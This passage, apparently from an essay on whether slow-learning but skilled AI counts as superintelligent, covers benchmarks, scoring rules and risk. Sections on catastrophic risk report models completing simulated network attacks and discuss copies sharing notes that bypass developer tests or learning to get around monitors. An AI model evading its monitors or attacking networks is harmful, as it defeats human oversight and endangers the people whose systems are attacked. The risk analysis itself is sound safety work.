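All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models might do much better. The studies also tested what participants could work out in one sitting, not how much practice they would need to become good at something difficult. They show that models with far more knowledge than any child could still be worse than a young child at certain small learning tasks, but they don't show whether that is true of the best models of late 2026.

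### Whether the learning lasts

If Astra learns a maze game on Monday, it has to learn the game again in a new session on Tuesday, unless its notes are still available. A person would probably remember at least part of the game, but ARC Prize did not test this, because each participant saw each game only once.

ARC-AGI-3, CL-bench and the grammar-book test measure how quickly a system learns, but not how long it remembers. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a system meets the standard proposed earlier for comparing an AI with a child, because that standard also covers retention.

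By late 2026, a released system usually kept what it had learned by writing it down. ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since 2024 and has drawn on their past conversations since 2025, and other developers offer similar features. Agents that write software can also save programs, which can be more useful than notes. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, Astra produced small programs for each game, including one that found routes through the maze and one that predicted where the patrols would go. Anyone who saved these programs could give them to another copy of Astra, which could then play the game well from the start.

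This works for knowledge that can be written as text or a program, such as a tax office's rules for a new form. It is harder to write down how to tell from a patient's face that she is getting worse. People learn that kind of skill through practice, and a neural network would most naturally store it in its weights.

Some companies do update a model's weights from use. In September 2025, the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, said that they several times a day retrained the model that suggests the next piece of code, based on which suggestions users accepted. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one took one and a half to two hours. This learning is fast in elapsed time, and it lasts. But the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Even if the company used only a small part of them, each update relied on far more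 attempts than a person could make in a lifetime. The fixed expert would also learn this way, with many copies practising at once.

Customers can also fine-tune a copy of a model on their own examples. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, launched a service for this called Tinker in October 2025. But someone has to collect the examples, start the training and check that the model hasn't lost other skills. None of these products lets a single copy of a leading model change its weights as it works and become steadily better at a job, as a new employee does.

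### How far skill and learning speed have come apart

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the best models available and could do professional programming, yet it failed at nearly all of the private games, which some members of the public could learn in minutes. The models were far more skilled than these players in many fields but still learned the games far less well.

By September, this was no longer true of the best systems. Astra had expert skill in many fields and also learned these games faster than people, at least when measured in moves. This fits the suggestion that broad training eventually produces a faster learner, but it isn't clear from ARC Prize's results whether Astra's speed comes from broad training, better use of its context or practice on similar games.

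Less advanced models also scored much higher on puzzles than on games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, tested in November, scored 96.5% on ARC Prize's original grid puzzles and 81.7% on the harder second set, but only 2.55% on the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the original puzzles and 0.42% on the games. The puzzles come with a few worked examples, while a player of the games has to learn everything by acting. The software around the models may account for part of the difference, as it did for Astra. Even so, a model can score nearly perfectly on one kind of unfamiliar problem and close to zero on another, so a single test can't establish that a system learns quickly in general.

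No experiment has shown a leading model to have anything near the fixed expert's thousandfold disadvantage on a task that was new to both the model and people. ARC-AGI-3 couldn't have shown a gap that large because it limits the number of moves. Patel estimates a disadvantage at least that large for self-driving cars, but those systems aren't fixed experts because they are not superhuman at law or chemistry.

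An AI with fixed expertise could still lag behind people in skills that take weeks or months to learn and that the learner has to keep. A test could give new employees and AI agents the same unfamiliar job for three months, count how many cases each handled before working unsupervised, and check at the end whether the AI could still do everything it could do at the start. A system might learn a game in fewer moves than any person and still do badly on this test, because it forgot between sessions or needed thousands of cases to learn what its colleagues learned from a few.

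## How a definition could weigh skill against learning

A system that beats every adult at its listed tasks but needs thousands of cases to learn a new job scores very high on those tasks and very low on learning. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how a definition treats these scores. A definition could average them, require a minimum in every domain, count only learning efficiency, report each score without a total, or score the system over a period in which new tasks keep arriving.

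To compare these rules, suppose learning is one of ten equally weighted domains. The fixed expert scores 0 in learning and 100 in each of the other nine. The fast novice scores 100 in learning and 20 in each of the other nine.

| Rule | Fixed expert | Fast novice | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 28 | Expert |
| Minimum | 0 | 20 | Novice |
| Learning only | 0 | 100 | Novice |
| Profile without a total | 100 in nine, 0 in learning | 20 in nine, 100 in learning | No ranking |
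| Period in which 10% of tasks are new | 90 | 26 | Expert |
| Period in which 50% of tasks are new | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| Period in which 90% of tasks are new | 10 | 74 | Novice |

### Averages and missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues average a model's scores across ten domains. The average is easy to calculate and every improvement raises it, so it is useful for tracking progress. It more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although both models scored zero for memory storage.

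The main objection is that an average can hide a missing ability. A system that scored 90 in every domain, including learning, would get the same total as the fixed expert, and a buyer who saw only the totals couldn't tell them apart. Averaging assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another, which Fourati (2025) calls "compensability" in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that this assumption doesn't suit intelligence, because abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning relies on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

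One remedy is to give learning more weight. If learning counts for a share *w* of the total, the expert scores 100(1 − *w*) and the novice scores 20(1 − *w*) + 100*w*. They tie when *w* is 4/9, or about 44%, and the expert scores higher at any lower weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable, but their framework includes no method for deciding whether learning should count for 10% or 44%.

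### Minimums and weak domains

A minimum rule can use the lowest domain score as the overall score, which gives the expert 0 and the novice 20. It can instead require a pass mark in every domain. With a pass mark of 50, both systems fail, the expert because of learning and the novice because of every other domain.

This makes sense when a job needs every ability. An examiner wouldn't license a pilot who navigates brilliantly but can't land.

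The drawback of this rule is that one weak domain decides the result. The fixed expert would still score 0 if it lost nearly all its skill in law, chemistry and everything else. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0, so the score doesn't reflect any of the progress between them.

The result also depends on how a committee divides the domains. Suppose it merges learning with memory and averages the two scores. The expert, which scores 100 in memory, then gets 50 in the merged domain, and that is its new minimum. The novice's minimum is still 20, so the expert is now ahead, though neither system has changed. A committee could easily do this. Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties, but they admit that testers may find them hard to separate.

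### Between an average and a minimum

Fourati proposes a family of formulas that runs from the average to the minimum:

*M* = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*r*</sup>) / 10]<sup>1/*r*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the domain scores. When *r* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *r* falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score. At *r* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati's combined score averages the results for all values of *r* from −1 to 1. The table gives his figures for GPT-5, for which he uses a total of 58% instead of 57%.

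| | Fixed expert | Fast novice | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*r* = 1) | 90 | 28 | 58 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 81 | 25 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*r* = 0) | 0 | 23 | 16 |
| *r* = −1 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Combined score | 36 | 24 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is above zero even though its ten scores include a zero, which would normally make the mean zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing, and the choice of that number can decide the ranking. Replacing a zero with a millionth of the full score gives the expert a geometric mean of 25, above the novice's, but using a hundred-millionth lowers the expert's mean to 16, below the novice's.

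The combined score penalises a missing ability far more than a weak one. Raising the expert's learning score from 0 to 30 would lift its combined score from 36 to 88, though it would still be a poor learner. The combined score could therefore easily be high for a system that learns slowly, even though it would be low for one that can't learn at all.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's combined score of 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's second set of grid puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. But percentages on unrelated tests can't be compared directly, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

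### Counting only learning

If only learning efficiency counts, the expert scores 0 and the novice 100. The argument for this rule is that skill can come from preparation. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that high scores on familiar kinds of task don't show how a system will do on kinds it wasn't prepared for.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, makes the same point about robots. A robot may have thousands of skills and no way to learn another, so a large but fixed set of skills is weak evidence of adaptability. The survey adds that fast learning within a narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth.

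The main objection to counting only learning is that a system can get full marks before it can do anything useful. Another problem is practical: test designers have to keep replacing tests of learning as developers train for them. Aguilera Briones rates Chollet's definition highly for being testable and general, but only "partial" for stability, because scores on the first and second ARC tests aren't comparable. A law that specified a score on one version would soon be out of date.

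### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues propose publishing a profile of this kind. They write that a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, and that one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many.

A profile keeps all ten results, which readers couldn't recover from a single score such as an average of 90. They can still calculate an average or a minimum from the profile. A profile can also report learning speed in several units, so that each reader can use the figure that matters to them. For example, the fixed expert's entry could read "10,000 attempts; 417 days for one copy; one hour for 10,000 copies that can practise in parallel".

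But the profiles alone can't establish whether the expert, ahead in nine domains, is more intelligent than the novice, ahead in one. Deciding whether a system is superintelligent requires a rule for turning ten scores into a yes or a no. Burnell and colleagues use such a rule to interpret their profiles, since "above the median in all ten" is a minimum rule.

It can also be unclear what a low result means in practice. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to think each faculty matters for real work, but say researchers still need to show this.

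### Scoring a system while new tasks arrive

A job tests both skill and learning, because some of the work is familiar and some is new. Let *p* be the share of tasks that are new during a given period. Suppose the expert scores 0 on new tasks because the period ends before it becomes competent, and the novice scores 80 because it is competent almost from the start. Their overall scores are:

expert = 100(1 − *p*)

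novice = 20(1 − *p*) + 80*p*

The expert and the novice both score 50 when half the work is new (*p* = 0.5). The expert scores higher if less of it is new, and the novice scores higher if more is.

When a tenth of the tasks are new, the expert scores 90, the same as under the average. In an average, the weight on learning works much like an assumption about how much of the work will be new. One could therefore choose the weight by finding out how often the system will meet tasks it can't yet do.

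Not every unfamiliar task counts as new in this sense. In the *Physical AI* survey, the test is whether a system's existing competence is still enough. A robot that grips an object with an unfamiliar texture may only be using a skill it already has. Anyone who counts every unfamiliar task as new will overestimate *p* and underrate the expert.

If ten new tasks appear in a year alongside 1,000 existing ones, and all tasks count equally, the share of new tasks, *p*, is only about 1%. The expert then scores 99 and the novice 21. The novice outscores the expert only if new tasks make up a large share of the work.

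### More time and more copies

The tie moves if the expert has time to finish learning. Suppose it scores 0 on a new task until it is competent and 80 afterwards. If an employer needs the task done for 20,000 hours, the expert practises for the first half and is competent for the second, so it averages 40. If *e* is its average on new tasks, the tie is at:

*p* = 80 / (160 − *e*)

With an average of 40, the tie occurs when 67% of the work is new, up from 50%, and the novice wins only above that share.

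Pooling experience has the same effect. The next table assumes that each new task lasts 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, and that copies of the expert can divide the practice among themselves. It leaves out the novice's ten hours of practice.

| Copies of the expert | Hours until competent | Expert's average on new tasks | Share of new tasks at the tie | Same, if the novice also learns the old tasks |
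|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 500 | 60 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 76 | 95% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 80 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The calculation so far is unfair to the novice because it keeps the novice's score on the old tasks at 20, although 1,000 copies of it could learn all of those tasks in ten hours. The last column corrects for this. After learning them, the novice would score 80 on everything, and a single copy of the expert would fall behind once more than 20% of the tasks were new.

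Copies help only as far as they can divide the practice. The *Physical AI* survey gives a lower limit on how long a team takes to finish a job:

time ≥ max(*W* / *N*, *L*)

Here *W* is how long the job would take one agent, *N* is the number of agents, and *L* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If that chain takes 100 hours, even a million copies of the expert can't learn the task in less time than that, and the tie stays at 95%. If the chain takes 5,000 hours, no number of copies can learn a 2,000-hour task in time, and the tie stays at 50%.

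This rule ignores the resources needed to run all those copies, unless the evaluator adds them. A separate survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends reporting the extra resources each added task requires along with final performance, and retesting old tasks whenever a system acquires a new ability.

Scoring a system over a period comes closest to measuring what people want from a worker, but it takes the longest, and developers may have replaced the system before the result is in. The result also depends on *p*, which varies by job and is hard to predict, so a single value for all human work would be little more than a guess.

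### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Each rule can be used to answer a different question, so the choice should depend on what people will use the definition for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes: settling whether a system qualifies, giving people a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions. A forecaster needs a number that changes as systems improve, which favours an average. Someone who wants to trigger precautions early will accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a contract.

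Aguilera Briones applies several definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. A definition based on performance could support the claim if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Definitions based on psychological tests or on learning didn't support it, and one based on replacing workers left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing them. He chose and rated the definitions himself, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would rate them the same way. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict on learning predates GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Newer evidence wouldn't resolve the basic disagreement, though, because different rules rank the fixed expert and the fast novice differently even when their abilities are fully known.

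An employer who wants to replace workers should score a system over a period, using a value of *p* taken from the job. If 2% of the work in a payroll office is new, the expert scores 98 and the novice 21. If 80% of the work in a failing department is new, the novice outscores the expert by 68 to 20. The employer can fairly count pooled experience, because she cares about time and cost, not the number of attempts. But such a score measures economic value as well as ability. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind. Burnell and colleagues warn that tests of separate faculties can't replace a trial on the actual work.

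Someone who wants to understand intelligence should use a profile that scores skill and learning separately. For example, a researcher who asks whether broad training makes a system learn faster needs both scores, because a single total would mix the cause with the effect. She should also report how many attempts the system makes at each task, counting those made by every copy.

A contract or law needs a yes-or-no answer, so a pass mark in each domain suits it best. The marks can differ, so a hospital regulator might require near-perfect diagnosis but only ordinary learning speed. The developer of a rejected system would know which marks it missed. If the law used an average instead, the fixed expert would pass with 90 points, even if the law was meant to regulate systems that can adapt to anything.

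In the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, money depends on how AGI is defined. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports indicate that the terms in force from 2019 initially let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft would keep some of its exclusive rights until the panel verified one.

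Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The fixed expert might earn that much from drug design and legal work without learning a new task. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the profit standard because narrow products can make billions, as the iPhone did.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, records that in February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. The published terms don't explain the change, so it doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable, but a date is easier to check than a level of intelligence.

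People who choose a rule by its purpose can pick the purpose that suits them. A company selling a fixed expert would favour an average, while one selling a fast novice would favour a test of learning. Aguilera Briones therefore wants a public record of who wrote a definition, who gains from how it classifies systems, who certifies the result and who may change the terms. A financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong, but changing the weights, domains or pass marks can reverse a ranking, so the parties should fix them before anyone tests the system.

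## What slow learning would change about catastrophic risk

A system can do great damage with the skills it already has. If the fixed expert's 1,000 tasks include breaking into computer networks, it can do that on the day of its release. Slow learning matters more when the situation keeps changing, or when people notice what the system is doing and respond. The effect of slow learning on the risk of a catastrophe, meaning harm so great that a society couldn't easily recover, depends on the kind of harm and on how long the system stays slow.

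### Harms that need only skill

To test how well AI systems attack networks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

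A success rate of 30% is enough for an attacker with many possible targets, even if the model learns nothing from failed attempts. If each of ten attempts independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%.

So a released model with fixed weights can be dangerous even if it keeps nothing from one attack to the next. But the simulated network was an easy target because AISI had given the model access to it, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

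AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.

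Zero Energy is weaker evidence about slow learners than The Last Ones, because the models seem to have learned during the runs. Mathur reports that the models tested their own hypotheses and adapted to unfamiliar problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that they "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". The fixed expert would probably have got stuck if the network had required a technique it didn't know. The Astra models can adapt within a session, so their fixed weights are no reason to assume that they are harmless in unfamiliar situations.

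### When people respond

In a real company, a security team might notice the attack, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

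GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours, so a company that doesn't check its alerts until Monday morning could be too late to stop an attack that began on Saturday.

A system that learns slowly can still deal with people who respond to its actions if it is already prepared for their responses. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, who responded to every move, because its methods applied to any legal position. Slow learning becomes a weakness when people do something that the system's existing skills don't cover.

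Taking and keeping control of a country would probably involve many such surprises, as soldiers, courts and foreign governments tried new countermeasures. If the defenders changed their methods every month, a single copy of the fixed expert, which needs more than a year to learn a new task, would never catch up. Thousands of copies might, but only if they could divide the practice among themselves.

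Human opponents make that difficult because they may change their methods after the first failed attempt, and each failure helps them find out who is attacking. The copies could practise on simulated opponents instead, but the simulation would have to predict how people will react to something they have never faced.

### Keeping learning separate from action

Drexler sees the separation of skill from learning as an opportunity to make AI safer. He argues that controlling an AI system requires fairly predictable behaviour. If a system had to learn whenever it used its skills, it would keep changing and might become unstable. Since a system can use its skills without learning, a developer can train it, test it, and then release a version that stays the same. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* adds that developers can also control what a system learns by filtering its training data.

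Learning would continue in the central development process that pools experience from all the copies. Drexler wants developers to test each improved version before distributing it, with some AI services criticising the others' proposals or looking for weaknesses in their products. Even a superintelligent system that acts in the world wouldn't need to be able to develop new AI systems.

Under this proposal, the system's inability to learn during use is a safety feature, because it prevents the system from gradually discovering how to get around the people and software that monitor it. But the system may already have that skill when training ends, so the proposal depends on good tests before release.

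Drexler writes that his approach would reduce the problem of controlling AI agents but not solve it, and that AI services could "empower bad actors". A stable, predictable system that is good at attacking networks is useful to anyone who obtains a copy.

### Why a test says less about a system that changes

Suppose testers put a system in 1,000 situations and it behaves dangerously in none of them. If it were dangerous in 0.3% of such situations, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.997<sup>1,000</sup>). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

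This reasoning assumes that people keep using the same system in similar situations. If the system learns on the job for six months after the test, the result describes what it was like before. It may have become safer or more dangerous since then, and no one can tell which from the old test.

A test result can go out of date when the model is updated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a retest of Claude Mythos Preview after AISI received a newer version. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. But someone who had read only the first result would have thought the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

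In this case, the developer produced a new version and AISI could test it. A system that learned during use could change just as much between tests without anyone noticing.

Slow learning would help here only if the total amount of experience is small. A single copy of the fixed expert would hardly change in a week, so a monthly test might be enough, but thousands of copies that pooled their experience could change much faster.

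Stored notes can change what a model does from one day to the next, even if its weights are fixed. But testers can read and delete these notes, which is much harder to do with something the model has learned in its weights.

### Pressure to let systems learn

Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that learn in use. A system that learned a company's methods as a new employee does would be worth a lot of money. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel as saying "it's genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs" because the models lack some fundamental capabilities. He thinks this, rather than stubborn managers, is why large companies haven't used language models to transform their work.

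This pressure is weaker for routine work. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a developer can train a model very inefficiently on a common task and still profit, because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions. But he thinks some jobs involve unfamiliar problems every day, and that developers can't prepare a model for all of them.

Copies can also adapt together while their weights stay fixed. If one copy finds a way past a new defence, it can write down what worked, and a thousand others can read the note before their next attempt. Notes may not be enough to teach a skill that takes long practice, but the group would still improve much faster than any one copy could alone.

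Drexler also wants copies to pool their experience, but in his scheme a central developer gathers that experience and tests each upgrade. Notes that pass directly from copy to copy bypass the test. A developer could require a check before any copy reads another's notes, but this would slow the learning that customers want.

### Whether a slow learner could build a fast one

A superintelligence that learns slowly might not stay slow. If it is better than every human researcher at designing AI, it could design a system that learns faster. It wouldn't need to learn quickly itself to do this, just as the engineers who built Deep Blue didn't need to be able to beat Kasparov. Faster learning is also known to be possible, because the human brain learns a great deal from little experience.

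The weak point of this argument is that research involves learning, because a researcher has to find out how each new design behaves. The fixed expert might use today's methods better than anyone and still need thousands of attempts to understand its own invention.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this is a real problem, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models know current AI methods well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists. The AI can write the method up, but a few papers won't teach much to a model that needs huge numbers of examples. An AI that had caught up with human researchers might fall behind them again after its first major inventions.

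Developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better data by itself, which is harder. Forethought thinks this is still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

Forethought concludes that both problems would slow progress, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements in AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time needed.

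The example assumes the same proportional delay at every step, which may not hold for a learner as slow as the fixed expert. If it needed 10,000 day-long training experiments to understand each new method, it would have to run most of them at the same time. Even in rounds of 100, the experiments would take more than three months, and all 10,000 would need computer chips. Forethought itself says that a shortage of computation, as opposed to data, could very plausibly prevent progress from accelerating.

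### Whether developers have made learning more efficient

Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve this problem, but he leaves for a later essay the question of whether systems that still learn inefficiently can do that. He criticises both people who dismiss the possibility that AI will speed up its own development and people who assume that it will quickly produce something godlike.

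Genewein and colleagues report that as AI methods have improved, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three per year, or perhaps six. But a model that needs less computation doesn't necessarily need fewer examples. Forethought concedes that much of the measured improvement may come from better data, and it isn't sure that training a model from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning.

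Forethought therefore doesn't rely on one solution. A model might instead learn mostly within its context window, practise on examples it generates from a small amount of real experience, or use a completely new design. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make learning within the context window more plausible, though those games last only minutes.

### Skills that need practice in the world

A learning algorithm that needs a thousand times fewer examples doesn't help if there are no examples to learn from. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but it contains few records of people doing these things step by step. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary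 instead of games.

Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. An AI that has never run a company can't tell whether its simulated company is realistic, so it might keep raising its scores on its own tests without getting better at the real job. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. He adds that some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product.

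Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to new work even when a trained network can't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind algorithm, learned both games by playing against itself. People's ability to learn evolved long before anyone studied physics or medicine. Developers could look for an algorithm that works on many different computer tasks, check it on a few real ones, and then collect data from the rest of the economy. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months.

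The chess example is weak support because both games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise them without limit. Human learning is a better example, but people need years of practice to become doctors or managers. Reed also doubts that AI researchers working in isolation could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

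Reed and Forethought agree that AI would need experience of real work to become good at most jobs. Forethought expects AI to take over most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid improvement in AI software. Reed expects a long and expensive process in which companies introduce AI one field at a time. Neither prediction has been tested, and Reed describes some of his claims as bombastic and partly guesswork.

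Even if Reed is right, his argument gives little reassurance about attacks on computer networks. He makes an exception for programming, where the text a model learns from is the work itself. Networks also consist largely of software, so developers can build realistic ones for practice, as AISI did for its tests. An AI that improved only inside a data centre might be bad at running a company and still be a very dangerous hacker.

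### How much AI now speeds up AI research

The latest outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

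The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check it fully. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

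METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration of AI research over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

However, the assessment mostly measured how fast models improve at well-defined tasks, not how many examples they need to learn something new. If AI helps developers produce more training data, models can improve twice as fast and still learn as inefficiently as before. McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which would surely include an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.
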